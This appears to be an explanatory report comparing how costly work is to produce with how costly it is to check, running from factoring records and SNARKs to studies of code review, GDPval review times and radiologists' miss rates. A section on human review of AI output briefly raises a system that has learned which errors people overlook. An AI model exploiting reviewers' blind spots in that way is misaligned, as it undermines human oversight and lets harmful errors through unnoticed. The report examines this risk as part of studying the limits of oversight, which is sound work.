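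Adding ten digits makes the factors much harder to find but hardly any harder to check. The same team had factored the 240-digit RSA-240 a few months earlier, using about 1,000 core-years. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team, told Hall in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that factoring RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250.

Hall was reporting on Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, who in September 2026 posted a 130-digit number with the words "divides RSA-260". Lu's only explanation was probably a joke about pencil and paper. Anyone could still confirm the claim with a single division.

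Later that month, Weis (2026) reported in *RSA-896* the factoring of a 270-digit number with Anthropic's Claude and printed both primes. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs), and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. If the computing time triples with every ten digits, the same job on 2020 processors would have taken about 24,000 core-years. Checking the result by multiplying the primes still takes 49 word multiplications.

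The checking ratio for RSA-896 is about 2 × 10¹⁶, a hundred times smaller than for RSA-250, even though the number is longer. Part of that drop comes from the difference in units, since a GPU does far more in a second than a processor core. But running time also fell, without a better algorithm. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks factoring records, describes the year's results as "faster engineering, not a math break".

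RSA keys in use today should have at least 2,048 bits. Nobody has publicly factored a number that long, so researchers extrapolate the work required from factoring records. Cryptographers state this work in *bits of security*, where k bits means that an attack takes about 2ᵏ steps. *New RSA number factored* gives about 74 bits for RSA-260 and 107 bits for a 2,048-bit key, so the longer key would take about 10¹⁰ times as much work. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as hard to factor as RSA-896, which would take around 10¹² GPU-years. Both estimates use a formula for the sieve's running time that is exact only in the limit of very long inputs, so they rely on actual records to set the scale. Nadia Heninger, another member of the RSA-250 team, says in UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* that researchers need regular records to keep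 key-size recommendations up to date.

All these figures are costs of the best known method, so they can fall when someone finds a better one. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures with them. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure.

There is no proof that factoring is hard. In late November 2026 Aaronson, citing several sources, said that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces the rumour to six AI-generated papers from Google Research. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that these papers only remove the unproven assumptions from the running-time analysis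 of an existing algorithm, the number field sieve. Such a proof puts an upper limit on the time factoring takes and doesn't rule out a faster algorithm.

### Gaps that designers choose

The designer of a *proof-of-work* puzzle sets the gap between solving and checking. The solver must find a number that, when hashed with some given data, produces an output starting with k zero bits. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so finding a solution takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, while checking one takes a single hash. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a scheme of this general kind in 1992 to deter junk email by requiring senders to do extra computation.

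Bitcoin uses a computational puzzle to decide who adds the next block of transactions to its ledger, and it adjusts the difficulty so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes. In late 2025 this took about 6 × 10²³ attempts per block, or roughly 2⁷⁹. Every participant can check the winning number with one attempt.

If the hash function behaves like a random function, the gap can be proved, because the only way to learn whether a number solves the puzzle is to try it. No one has proved the gap for SHA-256, the hash function Bitcoin uses, but many people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. The solution has no other use. The puzzle was designed to have a precisely known gap, unlike most work that people want done.

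A gap can be useful even if it doesn't count as one in complexity theory. In 1974, as a student, Ralph Merkle devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that an eavesdropper can hear. Alice sends Bob N puzzles, which are messages encrypted weakly enough that he can break one in N steps. Each contains a serial number and a strong key. Bob picks a puzzle at random, breaks it, and sends back the serial number. Alice looks up the matching strong key, which they now share. The eavesdropper hears the serial number but doesn't know which puzzle it came from, and must break half of them on average, which takes about N²/2 steps.

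If N is a billion and each computer takes a billion steps a second, Alice and Bob each work for about a second and the eavesdropper needs about 16 years. Complexity theorists would not count this as a separation, because the eavesdropper's work grows only as N², which is polynomial in N. In practice, 16 years may or may not be long enough, and an eavesdropper with a thousand computers needs only about six days. Alice could send ten times as many puzzles, each ten times as hard, which multiplies the eavesdropper's work by a hundred. But at 50 bytes a puzzle, she would have to transmit 500 gigabytes. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved in 2009 that no key exchange that relies only on an ideal random hash function can achieve more than a quadratic gap.

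### When checking takes as long as finding

The subset-sum puzzle has short certificates for "yes" answers, but no one knows of short certificates for "no" answers. A problem that Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved in 2016 shows how much this asymmetry can matter. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question was whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour.

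The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. Such a colouring is a certificate that a computer can check against all 9,465 triples in well under a millisecond. Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that no such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. They wrote the problem as a logical formula and had SAT solvers work through a very large number of cases, which took about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof is almost 200 terabytes long, and reading it at a gigabyte per second would take more than two days.

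Each line of such a proof is a new condition that follows from the earlier ones. To confirm a line, the checker assumes that the condition is false and follows the forced consequences until it reaches a contradiction. SAT solvers also spend most of their time following forced consequences, so checking saves little beyond the effort of deciding where to look. It often takes about as long as solving, which makes the checking ratio about 1. Heule, Kullmann and Marek also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, but a checker has to repeat much of the original computation to rebuild the full proof from it.

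Checking such a proof leaves less to trust, because the checker is a much simpler program than the solver. Other researchers later confirmed the Pythagorean result using a checker that had a machine-checked proof of correctness. Lean, a proof assistant for ordinary mathematics, offers a similar benefit.

Heule's later solution of another colouring problem, Schur Number Five, produced a two-petabyte proof, ten times as long. Shorter proofs of these results may exist. These sizes establish only the length of the proofs that present solvers find.

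### Paying for a cheap check

Another way to get a quick check is to use a *SNARK* (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), a short certificate that a particular program, run on particular inputs, gave a particular output. In a widely used version that Jens Groth published in 2016, the certificate can be as short as 128 bytes. Checking it takes a few milliseconds no matter how long the program ran, provided the inputs the checker must read are short.

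The prover does the work of producing the certificate. In 2025, proving a run of an ordinary program took somewhere between a hundred thousand and a million times as much processor time as the run itself. Proving a one-second run would therefore take between 28 hours and 12 days on a single core. Provers spread the work over many processors or GPUs. Engineers have been cutting the overhead quickly, so these figures will go out of date. Specialised systems for particular computations can have far lower overhead.

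Someone who doubts the output of a one-second program can rerun it, so at these overheads a SNARK reduces total computing only if at least a hundred thousand people would otherwise do so. Blockchains, where thousands of computers may need to confirm the same transactions, fall well short of that number. Some use SNARKs anyway because their designers care more about limiting each computer's work than about limiting the total. For longer programs, a SNARK saves the checker more work, but proving becomes impractical. A computation that takes one core a week would take nearly 2,000 core-years to prove, even at the lower overhead.

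A SNARK is called an "argument" because its guarantee holds only against provers with limited computing power. The guarantee is therefore a concrete-security claim, which can weaken as attacks improve. The 128-byte version relies on an elliptic curve that cryptographers credited with about 128 bits of security until 2016, when a better algorithm lowered the estimate to about 100. A SNARK also certifies only that the program ran correctly, so a buggy program's wrong output can still have a valid certificate.

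### The figures side by side

The table collects these cases. The times come from different kinds of hardware, so the ratios are accurate to within about a factor of ten at best. For Merkle's puzzles, "finding" is the eavesdropper's work and "checking" is Bob's. For SNARKs, "finding" is producing the certificate.

| Problem | Size | Cost to find | Cost to check | Ratio | Basis for the cost to find |
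|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WS1S sentences | up to 610 symbols | more than 10¹²⁵ gates to decide | no figure | none | proved bound |
| Factoring RSA-250 | 829 bits | 2,700 core-years | 50 nanoseconds | 2 × 10¹⁸ | best known method, measured |
| Factoring RSA-896 | 896 bits | 30 GPU-years | 50 nanoseconds | 2 × 10¹⁶ | best known method, measured |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit key | 2,048 bits | about 10¹² GPU-years | under a microsecond | about 10²⁶ | best known method, extrapolated |
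| Bitcoin proof-of-work | one block, late 2025 | 6 × 10²³ attempts | one attempt | 6 × 10²³ | proved for an ideal hash function, best known method for SHA-256 |
| Merkle's puzzles | a billion puzzles | 5 × 10¹⁷ steps | 10⁹ steps | 5 × 10⁸ | proved for ideal encryption, best known method for real ciphers |
| Pythagorean triples, "no" answer | numbers up to 7,825 | about 4 core-years | about the same | about 1 | best known method, measured |
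| SNARK for a program run | one second of computing | 10⁵ to 10⁶ core-seconds | a few milliseconds | about 10⁸ | typical provers in 2025 |

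## How many hours does it take a person to check a piece of work?

A computer can multiply two primes or test a hash in well under a second, but a person has to read most of the work that people want from each other or from AI systems to check it. Theorems can't be used to derive how long that takes, so researchers have to time people doing it. Few have, and they started and stopped timing at different points.

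### Office work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* covers the widest range of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and asked them to turn work from their own careers into tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or an engineering drawing. The time figures are for the 220 tasks that OpenAI published.

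Experts took 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, a checking ratio of 3.7. At median wages for each occupation, the expert's work costs $361 and the review $86.

For the 404 minutes, Patwardhan and colleagues relied on the experts who submitted the tasks to report how long the work takes in real life. Others in the same occupation corrected figures that looked wrong. The 109 minutes come from software that recorded how long graders spent. This average includes only each grader's first time seeing a task, so it covers reading the request and the reference files as well as the deliverable.

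Grading also differs from a manager's check of an assistant's work, because graders ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables and wrote justifications for their rankings. A manager who knows the task and has only one deliverable to read would probably need less than 109 minutes, but might need more if they have to be sure that every number is right. A grader can often see which of two spreadsheets is better without tracing every formula.

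The 404 minutes are uncertain too. A table of summary statistics in the same paper has a mean of 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the checking ratio to 5.2. A few very long tasks, one of them 100 hours, pull the mean up, and the median is only 5 hours.

### Trying the model first

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, which is 90 times as fast as the expert. To find out how much time this saves an expert who still has to check the result, Patwardhan and colleagues used a "try once, then fix it" formula:

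*expected time = M + R + (1 − w) · H*

M is the model's working time, R is the review time, and H is the time to do the task by hand. The model's win rate, w, is how often graders preferred its deliverable to the human expert's. The expert always spends M and R. If the deliverable falls short, which happens with probability 1 − w, the expert also spends H doing the task by hand.

GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Dividing 404 by 360 gives a speedup of 1.12. The model is 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it saves an average of 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours.

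By the same formula, trying the model first saves time only if the win rate w is greater than (M + R)/H. If the model's own time is negligible, this threshold is R/H, which is 1 divided by the checking ratio, or 27% here. GPT-4o worked 327 times as fast as the expert but won only 12.5% of comparisons, so the formula gives a speedup of 0.87, meaning that experts would have taken longer if they had tried it first. The later model o3 was only 161 times as fast, but it won 35.2% of comparisons and its speedup was 1.08.

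An expert could also keep asking for new attempts until one is good enough. With GPT-5 this takes (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes, for a speedup of 1.39.

Both results assume that the expert must redo a losing deliverable from scratch, which is often too pessimistic. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If only those needed a full redo and the rest were usable as they stood, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes and the speedup would be about 2.2.

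Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that the speedup with GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56. The low end assumes that fixing a failed deliverable takes as long as redoing it completely, and the high end assumes that it takes no time. The upper limit doesn't depend on how good the model is, because an expert who reviews every deliverable spends 109 minutes per task even if all of them are perfect. Only faster review can raise the speedup much above 3.6.

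A later measurement, a speedup of 1.3, falls inside this range. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared recorded times for experts who did the 220 tasks alone and experts who used AI, and found that those with AI took about 23% less time. The recorded times include prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting, so the figure needs no assumption about how much time a failed attempt takes.

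### Reading code

Programmers have measured how fast they read code since the 1970s. Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a formal inspection process used at IBM. Four people, typically a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, each study the code alone at about 125 lines an hour. They then go through it together at about 150 lines an hour, looking for errors and leaving the repairs for later.

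These speeds are for each person, so the team covers far fewer lines per person-hour. For 1,000 lines, each of the four members spends 8 hours preparing and 6.7 hours in meetings, for a total of about 59 person-hours, or 17 lines per person-hour. Fagan's rounded total for an inspection, including repairs and follow-up, is 90 to 100 person-hours. At 59 person-hours per 1,000 lines, inspecting a million lines would take one person about 29 years of full-time work.

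These figures are for operating-system code, and Fagan calls them conservative. At the insurance company Aetna, three to five people inspected a business program of 4,439 statements, reading four to six times as fast as the operating-system inspectors. The program took 46.5 working days, including design, coding, unit testing and inspection meetings. At the reported speeds, four people would have spent about 105 hours, or 13 eight-hour days, reading the design and the code. If the total includes all of that time, producing the program took about 33 days and the checking ratio was about 2.5. The ratio could be from about 2 to 4, depending on the number of inspectors and whether the total includes their preparation.

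More recent studies mostly concern one person reading alone. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used records from the Personal Software Process, a training programme in which programmers time their own work and log every defect they find. Their two data sets cover 371 and 246 programs. Programmers who reviewed faster removed a smaller share of the defects, even after the analysis adjusted for ability. Those who reviewed at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code.

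In a study of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, run by a company that sells reviewing software, 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour turned up fewer defects per line than average. Based on the study, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends staying below 500 lines an hour.

The Cisco data are weaker evidence because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may go faster through code with few defects, which would produce the same pattern. Kemerer and Paulk's programmers also logged the defects found later in compiling and testing, so one can calculate the share that each review missed.

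| Setting | Who reads | Lines per hour, each person | Person-hours per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system code (Fagan) | team of four | 125 alone, then 150 in a meeting | 59 |
| Business program at Aetna (Fagan) | team of three to five | 709 alone, then 539 in a meeting | 10 to 16 |
| Training exercises (Kemerer and Paulk) | the author | 200 | 5 |
| Reviews at Cisco (AgileConnection) | usually one colleague | 500 at most | 2 or more |

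The figures vary about thirtyfold, partly because some code is harder, some teams are larger, and some readers are more thorough. None of the figures means much without the share of defects that the readers found. In practice, organisations may spend even fewer hours. Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, found that even teams that review consistently may read faster than the recommended rate.

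### Checking code that an AI wrote

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI programming tools by the research organisation METR. In the trial, 16 developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do, each taking about two hours, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one.

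The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. On the 44 AI-assisted tasks with usable labels, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task.

That 9% share leaves out some of the checking. The researchers counted testing and debugging separately, although developers often find out whether the AI's code works by running it. Most projects also have a second developer review each change before accepting it, and the trial didn't measure that person's time. The 9% also includes some time spent cleaning up code, which is repair rather than checking.

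Three quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and all of them said they had to modify its code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, so they also spent time reading code they then threw away.

In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. This is a reason to be careful with people's own estimates of how much time a tool saved them. The developers' forecasts of how long a particular task would take were better, correlating at about 0.6 with the times they later reported. The GDPval task times are estimates of this more reliable kind.

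METR (2026) tried to update the result with a second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

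Timing has also become harder, because developers who use AI agents often work on something else while an agent runs, and some found it difficult to say how long a task had taken. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold change in their own speed. METR gives reasons to doubt estimates that large. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

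### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, after about six years of work, some of it with his graduate student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data, which dealt with thousands of separate cases.

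The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. Most papers get one or two. After four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify the computer calculations. They had run out of energy and did not intend to continue. The journal published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006. By then Hales had started a project to check every step by computer, which finished in 2014.

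Accounts of the refereeing give the number of years it lasted, not the hours the referees worked. If each referee spent a tenth of their working time on it, the total would be about five person-years, or nearly 10,000 person-hours. Hales and Ferguson spent at most about twelve person-years on the proof, so on this assumption the checking ratio was below 3, and the referees had still not finished checking.

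### What the clock includes

Much of the time in these measurements is spent learning the context. In Fagan's process, the preparation stage is for understanding the code. Inspectors find few errors during it, but it takes 8 of the 14.7 hours that each inspector spends per 1,000 lines.

A reviewer has to learn some context only once, so the average time per check falls as they check more work. Suppose a new reviewer needs 40 hours to learn how a program is organised and then reads 200 lines an hour. The first 200-line change takes 41 hours to check, and each later change of that size takes an hour. GDPval's figure of 109 minutes is for first-time reviews, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect the time to fall as a professional gets used to reviewing a model's work. The programmers in Kemerer and Paulk's data had written the code themselves, so they didn't have to learn this context.

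The figures also depend on who checks the work. GDPval's graders worked in the same occupation as the person who set the task. The developers in METR's trial had made an average of 1,500 changes to their projects. Only a few people in the world could have refereed the Kepler proof. All these checkers were roughly as skilled as whoever would otherwise have done the work, so we can infer little from their hours about how long someone would take to check a system that outperforms them. Such a person might need much longer, or might never reach a reliable verdict.

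Researchers also differ on whether to count repairs. GDPval's review time excludes them, and the formula then adds a complete redo for every failure. Fagan lists them separately, at 16 hours per 1,000 lines of code, and counting them would raise the 59 person-hours in the table to 75. Repairs also need checking, and if more than 5% of the material has changed, Fagan has the team reinspect all of it.

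Recorded times can make careless checking look efficient if errors aren't counted. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a financial brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, approves it and finishes in 6. The second analyst's time looks better, but someone else will have to find the two wrong figures later.

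### Which average?

Even with good data, a ratio such as GDPval's 3.7 can depend on how the times are averaged. Suppose that a long report takes 600 minutes to write and 100 to check, and a memo takes 30 minutes to write and 30 to check. The mean writing time divided by the mean checking time is 315/65, or 4.8, but the mean of the two individual ratios, 6 and 1, is 3.5.

GDPval's 3.7 is a ratio of means, which gives long tasks more weight and so is the better figure for planning a department's total hours. A mean of ratios gives every task equal weight and is closer to what someone can expect from a task picked at random.

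The two kinds of average can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a tool helps. Lijo constructs an example in which a tool slows people down on typical tasks and speeds them up on long ones. Work with the tool is about 21% slower by the mean of the ratios but about 10% faster by the ratio of means.

GDPval's speedup of 1.12 also depends on multiplying the average failure rate by the average task time. GPT-5 and the other models won most often on tasks of under two hours, and less often as tasks got longer. Suppose there were only two tasks, a 100-minute task the model always gets right and a 708-minute task it always gets wrong. The average task time is 404 minutes and the win rate is 50%, so the formula allows 202 minutes per task for redoing failures. The actual average is 354 minutes, because only the long task needs redoing. Multiplying the averages therefore makes the model look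 better than it is, although assuming a full redo after every failure has the opposite effect.

METR's first trial shows the same ambiguity in real data. Lijo reanalysed the 246 tasks and reproduced the 19% slowdown, a geometric mean that describes the effect on a typical task. The ratio of total hours, with the same adjustment for task difficulty, gives a 24% slowdown. Developers did each task only once, either with AI or without, so neither figure determines how often AI helped. The data are compatible with AI having saved time on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

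## How often do human checkers miss errors?

Reading speeds mean little unless we also know what share of the errors readers find at those speeds. The designer of a randomised verifier can calculate a bound on its error rate, but researchers have to measure the error rate of human checkers, usually by giving them work that contains known errors and counting how many they report.

The *detection rate* is the share of the defects present that a checker finds. It and the false acceptance rate add up to 100% if every wrong output contains exactly one defect, but not necessarily if some contain several. Suppose a program has nine faults and a reviewer has an even chance of noticing each one, independently of the others. The reviewer misses all nine, and so approves the program, only once in 512 times. But after the programmer fixes everything the reviewer reported, an average of 4.5 faults will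 remain. A reviewer can therefore reliably reject bad work and still leave many *escaped defects*, errors that remain after checking.

### Programs with known faults

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) reports an experiment in which 74 people looked for faults in short programs. There were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals at NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who had ten years' experience on average. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 faults in total, more than half of them mistakes that the original programmers had made. Each person checked three programs, using a different method for each: reading the code, running the program on inputs chosen from its specification, and running it on inputs chosen to execute every statement.

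On average, people found 50% of the faults in a program, with individual results ranging from none to all. The professionals also averaged 50%, and they spent about two and three quarter hours on each program, or roughly 85 lines an hour. Kemerer and Paulk's programmers reviewed their own code more than twice as fast and found more than half of the defects. People who spent longer on a program did not find more faults in it.

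The professionals did best when they read the code, finding 16 percentage points more of the faults than with the other two methods. People who ran the programs used inputs that made only 68% of the faults show up in the output, and they missed 30% of those even though the program had printed the wrong results.

The professionals believed they had found 75% of the faults. Their estimates correlated fairly well with their results when they had read the code (0.79), but had no detectable relation to their results when they had run the program on inputs chosen from its specification. An employer who asks checkers how thorough they were may therefore get a figure that is much too high.

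### Flaws nobody has warned about

Basili and Selby's participants knew they were looking for faults, but a reviewer at work often has a vaguer task. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 developers to review about 140 lines of Java code that manages employees' holidays. They told the developers the study was about code review and did not mention security.

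The researchers had planted one security flaw in each developer's copy. For 80 developers it was an SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which the program pastes whatever the user types into a database command, so an attacker can type part of the command. For the other 66, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one makes sense, which a user can exploit. Both flaws come from failing to check the user's input.

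In the first review, 52 of the 80 developers (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw. The researchers then told the developers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and 7 found the negative-number flaw. Even after learning that there was a flaw in the 140 lines, 60 of the 146 developers (41%) did not find it.

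Many of those who succeeded the second time said they had been checking whether the code worked, not whether it was secure. Eight people who missed the negative-number flaw had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. Years of professional experience didn't predict who found the flaw in the first review. Developers who reviewed code often, or who usually thought about vulnerabilities while programming, did better. Developers in general may do worse than these participants, because Braz and colleagues excluded people who had skimmed the first review.

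A checker can also raise their detection rate by reporting more problems. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none of the developers found all seven, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A high detection rate is therefore impressive only if the checker leaves most of the correct work unflagged.

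### When experts disagree

For most professional work, nobody has a list of the errors, but researchers can still measure how often two experts reach the same verdict. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts who compared the same deliverables agreed 71% of the time.

We can turn this into a rough error rate. If one of two deliverables really is better and each expert independently picks it with probability a, two experts agree, by both being right or both being wrong, with probability a² + (1 − a)². This equals 0.71 when a is about 0.82, so a single expert would pick the worse deliverable about 18% of the time. The calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake, although graders also considered style and layout, where experts can reasonably differ. But experts who share a bias, such as a liking for polished formatting, can agree and both be wrong.

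NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ran a similar test on its own reviewing. In 2014 and again in 2021, two separate committees reviewed the same tenth of the submissions, 166 papers the first time and 882 the second. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers the first had accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, so a committee choosing at random would have rejected about three quarters of the papers the other accepted. Rejections were more consistent. At that acceptance rate, these figures imply that about five in six papers rejected by one committee were also rejected by the other.

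Reviewers can also agree on a verdict for different reasons. Kim and colleagues compared individual criticisms in the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the points the first had raised. If reviewers noticed problems independently of each other, this share would estimate one reviewer's detection rate. The estimate is too high if some problems are obvious to everyone, and too low if many criticisms are mistaken or matters of taste. Scientists from the same fields judged that only 48% of the criticisms by each paper's top-rated human reviewer were correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

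### Inattention and rare errors

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals on long watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. After the first half-hour, they detected 10% to 15% fewer jumps. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

Mackworth's result may not carry over to people who check documents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A report or program also remains available, so a reader whose attention lapses can reread it.

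But people also miss rare things in images they can study for as long as they like. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated baggage scans for target objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This increase in the miss rate when targets are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*.

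In *signal detection theory*, whether a checker reports a target depends on their *sensitivity*, which is how well they can tell a target from a harmless item, and their *criterion*, which is how much evidence they want before they report one. A stricter criterion leads to more misses but fewer false alarms. Lower sensitivity increases at least one kind of error without reducing the other.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect about as strongly as novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported larger effects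 than big ones, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the study session. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in normal work and 27% in the session, but this difference was not statistically significant.

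The radiologists in the clinic seem to have been worse at telling cancers from healthy cases, as well as stricter about what they flagged. In the standard model, a radiologist who misses 12% of cancers and wrongly flags 27% of healthy cases would wrongly flag only about 10% after becoming strict enough to miss 30% of cancers. The radiologists in the clinic wrongly flagged 20%. Rarity may not be the whole cause, because the clinic and the study session differed in more than the number of cancers. Inattention may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, traced most misses of rare targets to wandering attention in an experiment with 60 volunteers.

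However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that neither experts nor novices missed rare lesions more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was easy and people made few mistakes in any condition.

### Why a more accurate AI can be harder to check

Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that human reviewers should catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves, because people check less when errors are rare. The argument concerns the human review that laws such as the EU AI Act rely on.

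Applied to 1,000 AI outputs, Wolfe's figures give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If half the outputs are wrong, a reviewer who misses 7% of the errors catches 465 and lets 35 through. If only 1% are wrong, a reviewer who misses 30% catches 7 and lets 3 through. The approved work is much better in the second case, even though the reviewer is about four times as likely to miss any given error. Even without review, the more accurate system would produce only 10 errors, fewer than the 35 that get past the reviewer of the less accurate one.

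So a fall in the detection rate doesn't make a more accurate system worse overall, but it weakens the argument that a person will catch whatever the system gets wrong. This matters most when a rare error could do great harm or when a system has learned which errors people overlook. Also, someone who counts only the errors that reviewers report would find 7 in 1,000 and overestimate the system's accuracy.

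It is uncertain how strongly this applies to people who check AI output. All these experiments involve spotting something in an image, which differs from finding a wrong inference in a legal brief. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. In some related tasks, where people sort items one at a time without feedback, they instead begin to count more borderline items as the rare kind. Reviewers of AI output seldom learn straight away whether they were right, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. But radiologists in a clinic rarely get immediate feedback either, and they still missed 30% of the cancers that Evans and colleagues had inserted.

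According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts of images in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms.

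Later attempts had more success, though some would be hard to use at work. People find more of the rare targets if the experimenter falsely tells them they have missed some, but an employer could hardly keep doing this for long. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying people unequally for different targets also helps, although rarity still influenced the searchers more than pay did. Another idea is to insert test cases with known answers into normal work, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not detect more than having two people screen every image.

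### Checking more than once

One way to compensate for unreliable checkers is to use several. If three reviewers work independently, each finds 60% of defects, and every defect is equally easy to find, all three miss a given defect with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%.

Now suppose that 15% of the defects are invisible to everyone, for example because nobody on the team knows about that kind of mistake. A reviewer who finds 60% of all defects must then find 0.6/0.85, or about 71%, of the visible ones. Three such reviewers together miss all of the invisible defects and 0.29³ of the visible ones, which comes to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.025, or about 17% of all defects, and adding more reviewers can't bring this below 15%.

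| Number of reviewers | Missed, if all defects are equally easy to find | Missed, if 15% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 17% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 15.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 15.0% |

Nobody looking at one reviewer's results could tell which column applies, because the first row is the same in both.

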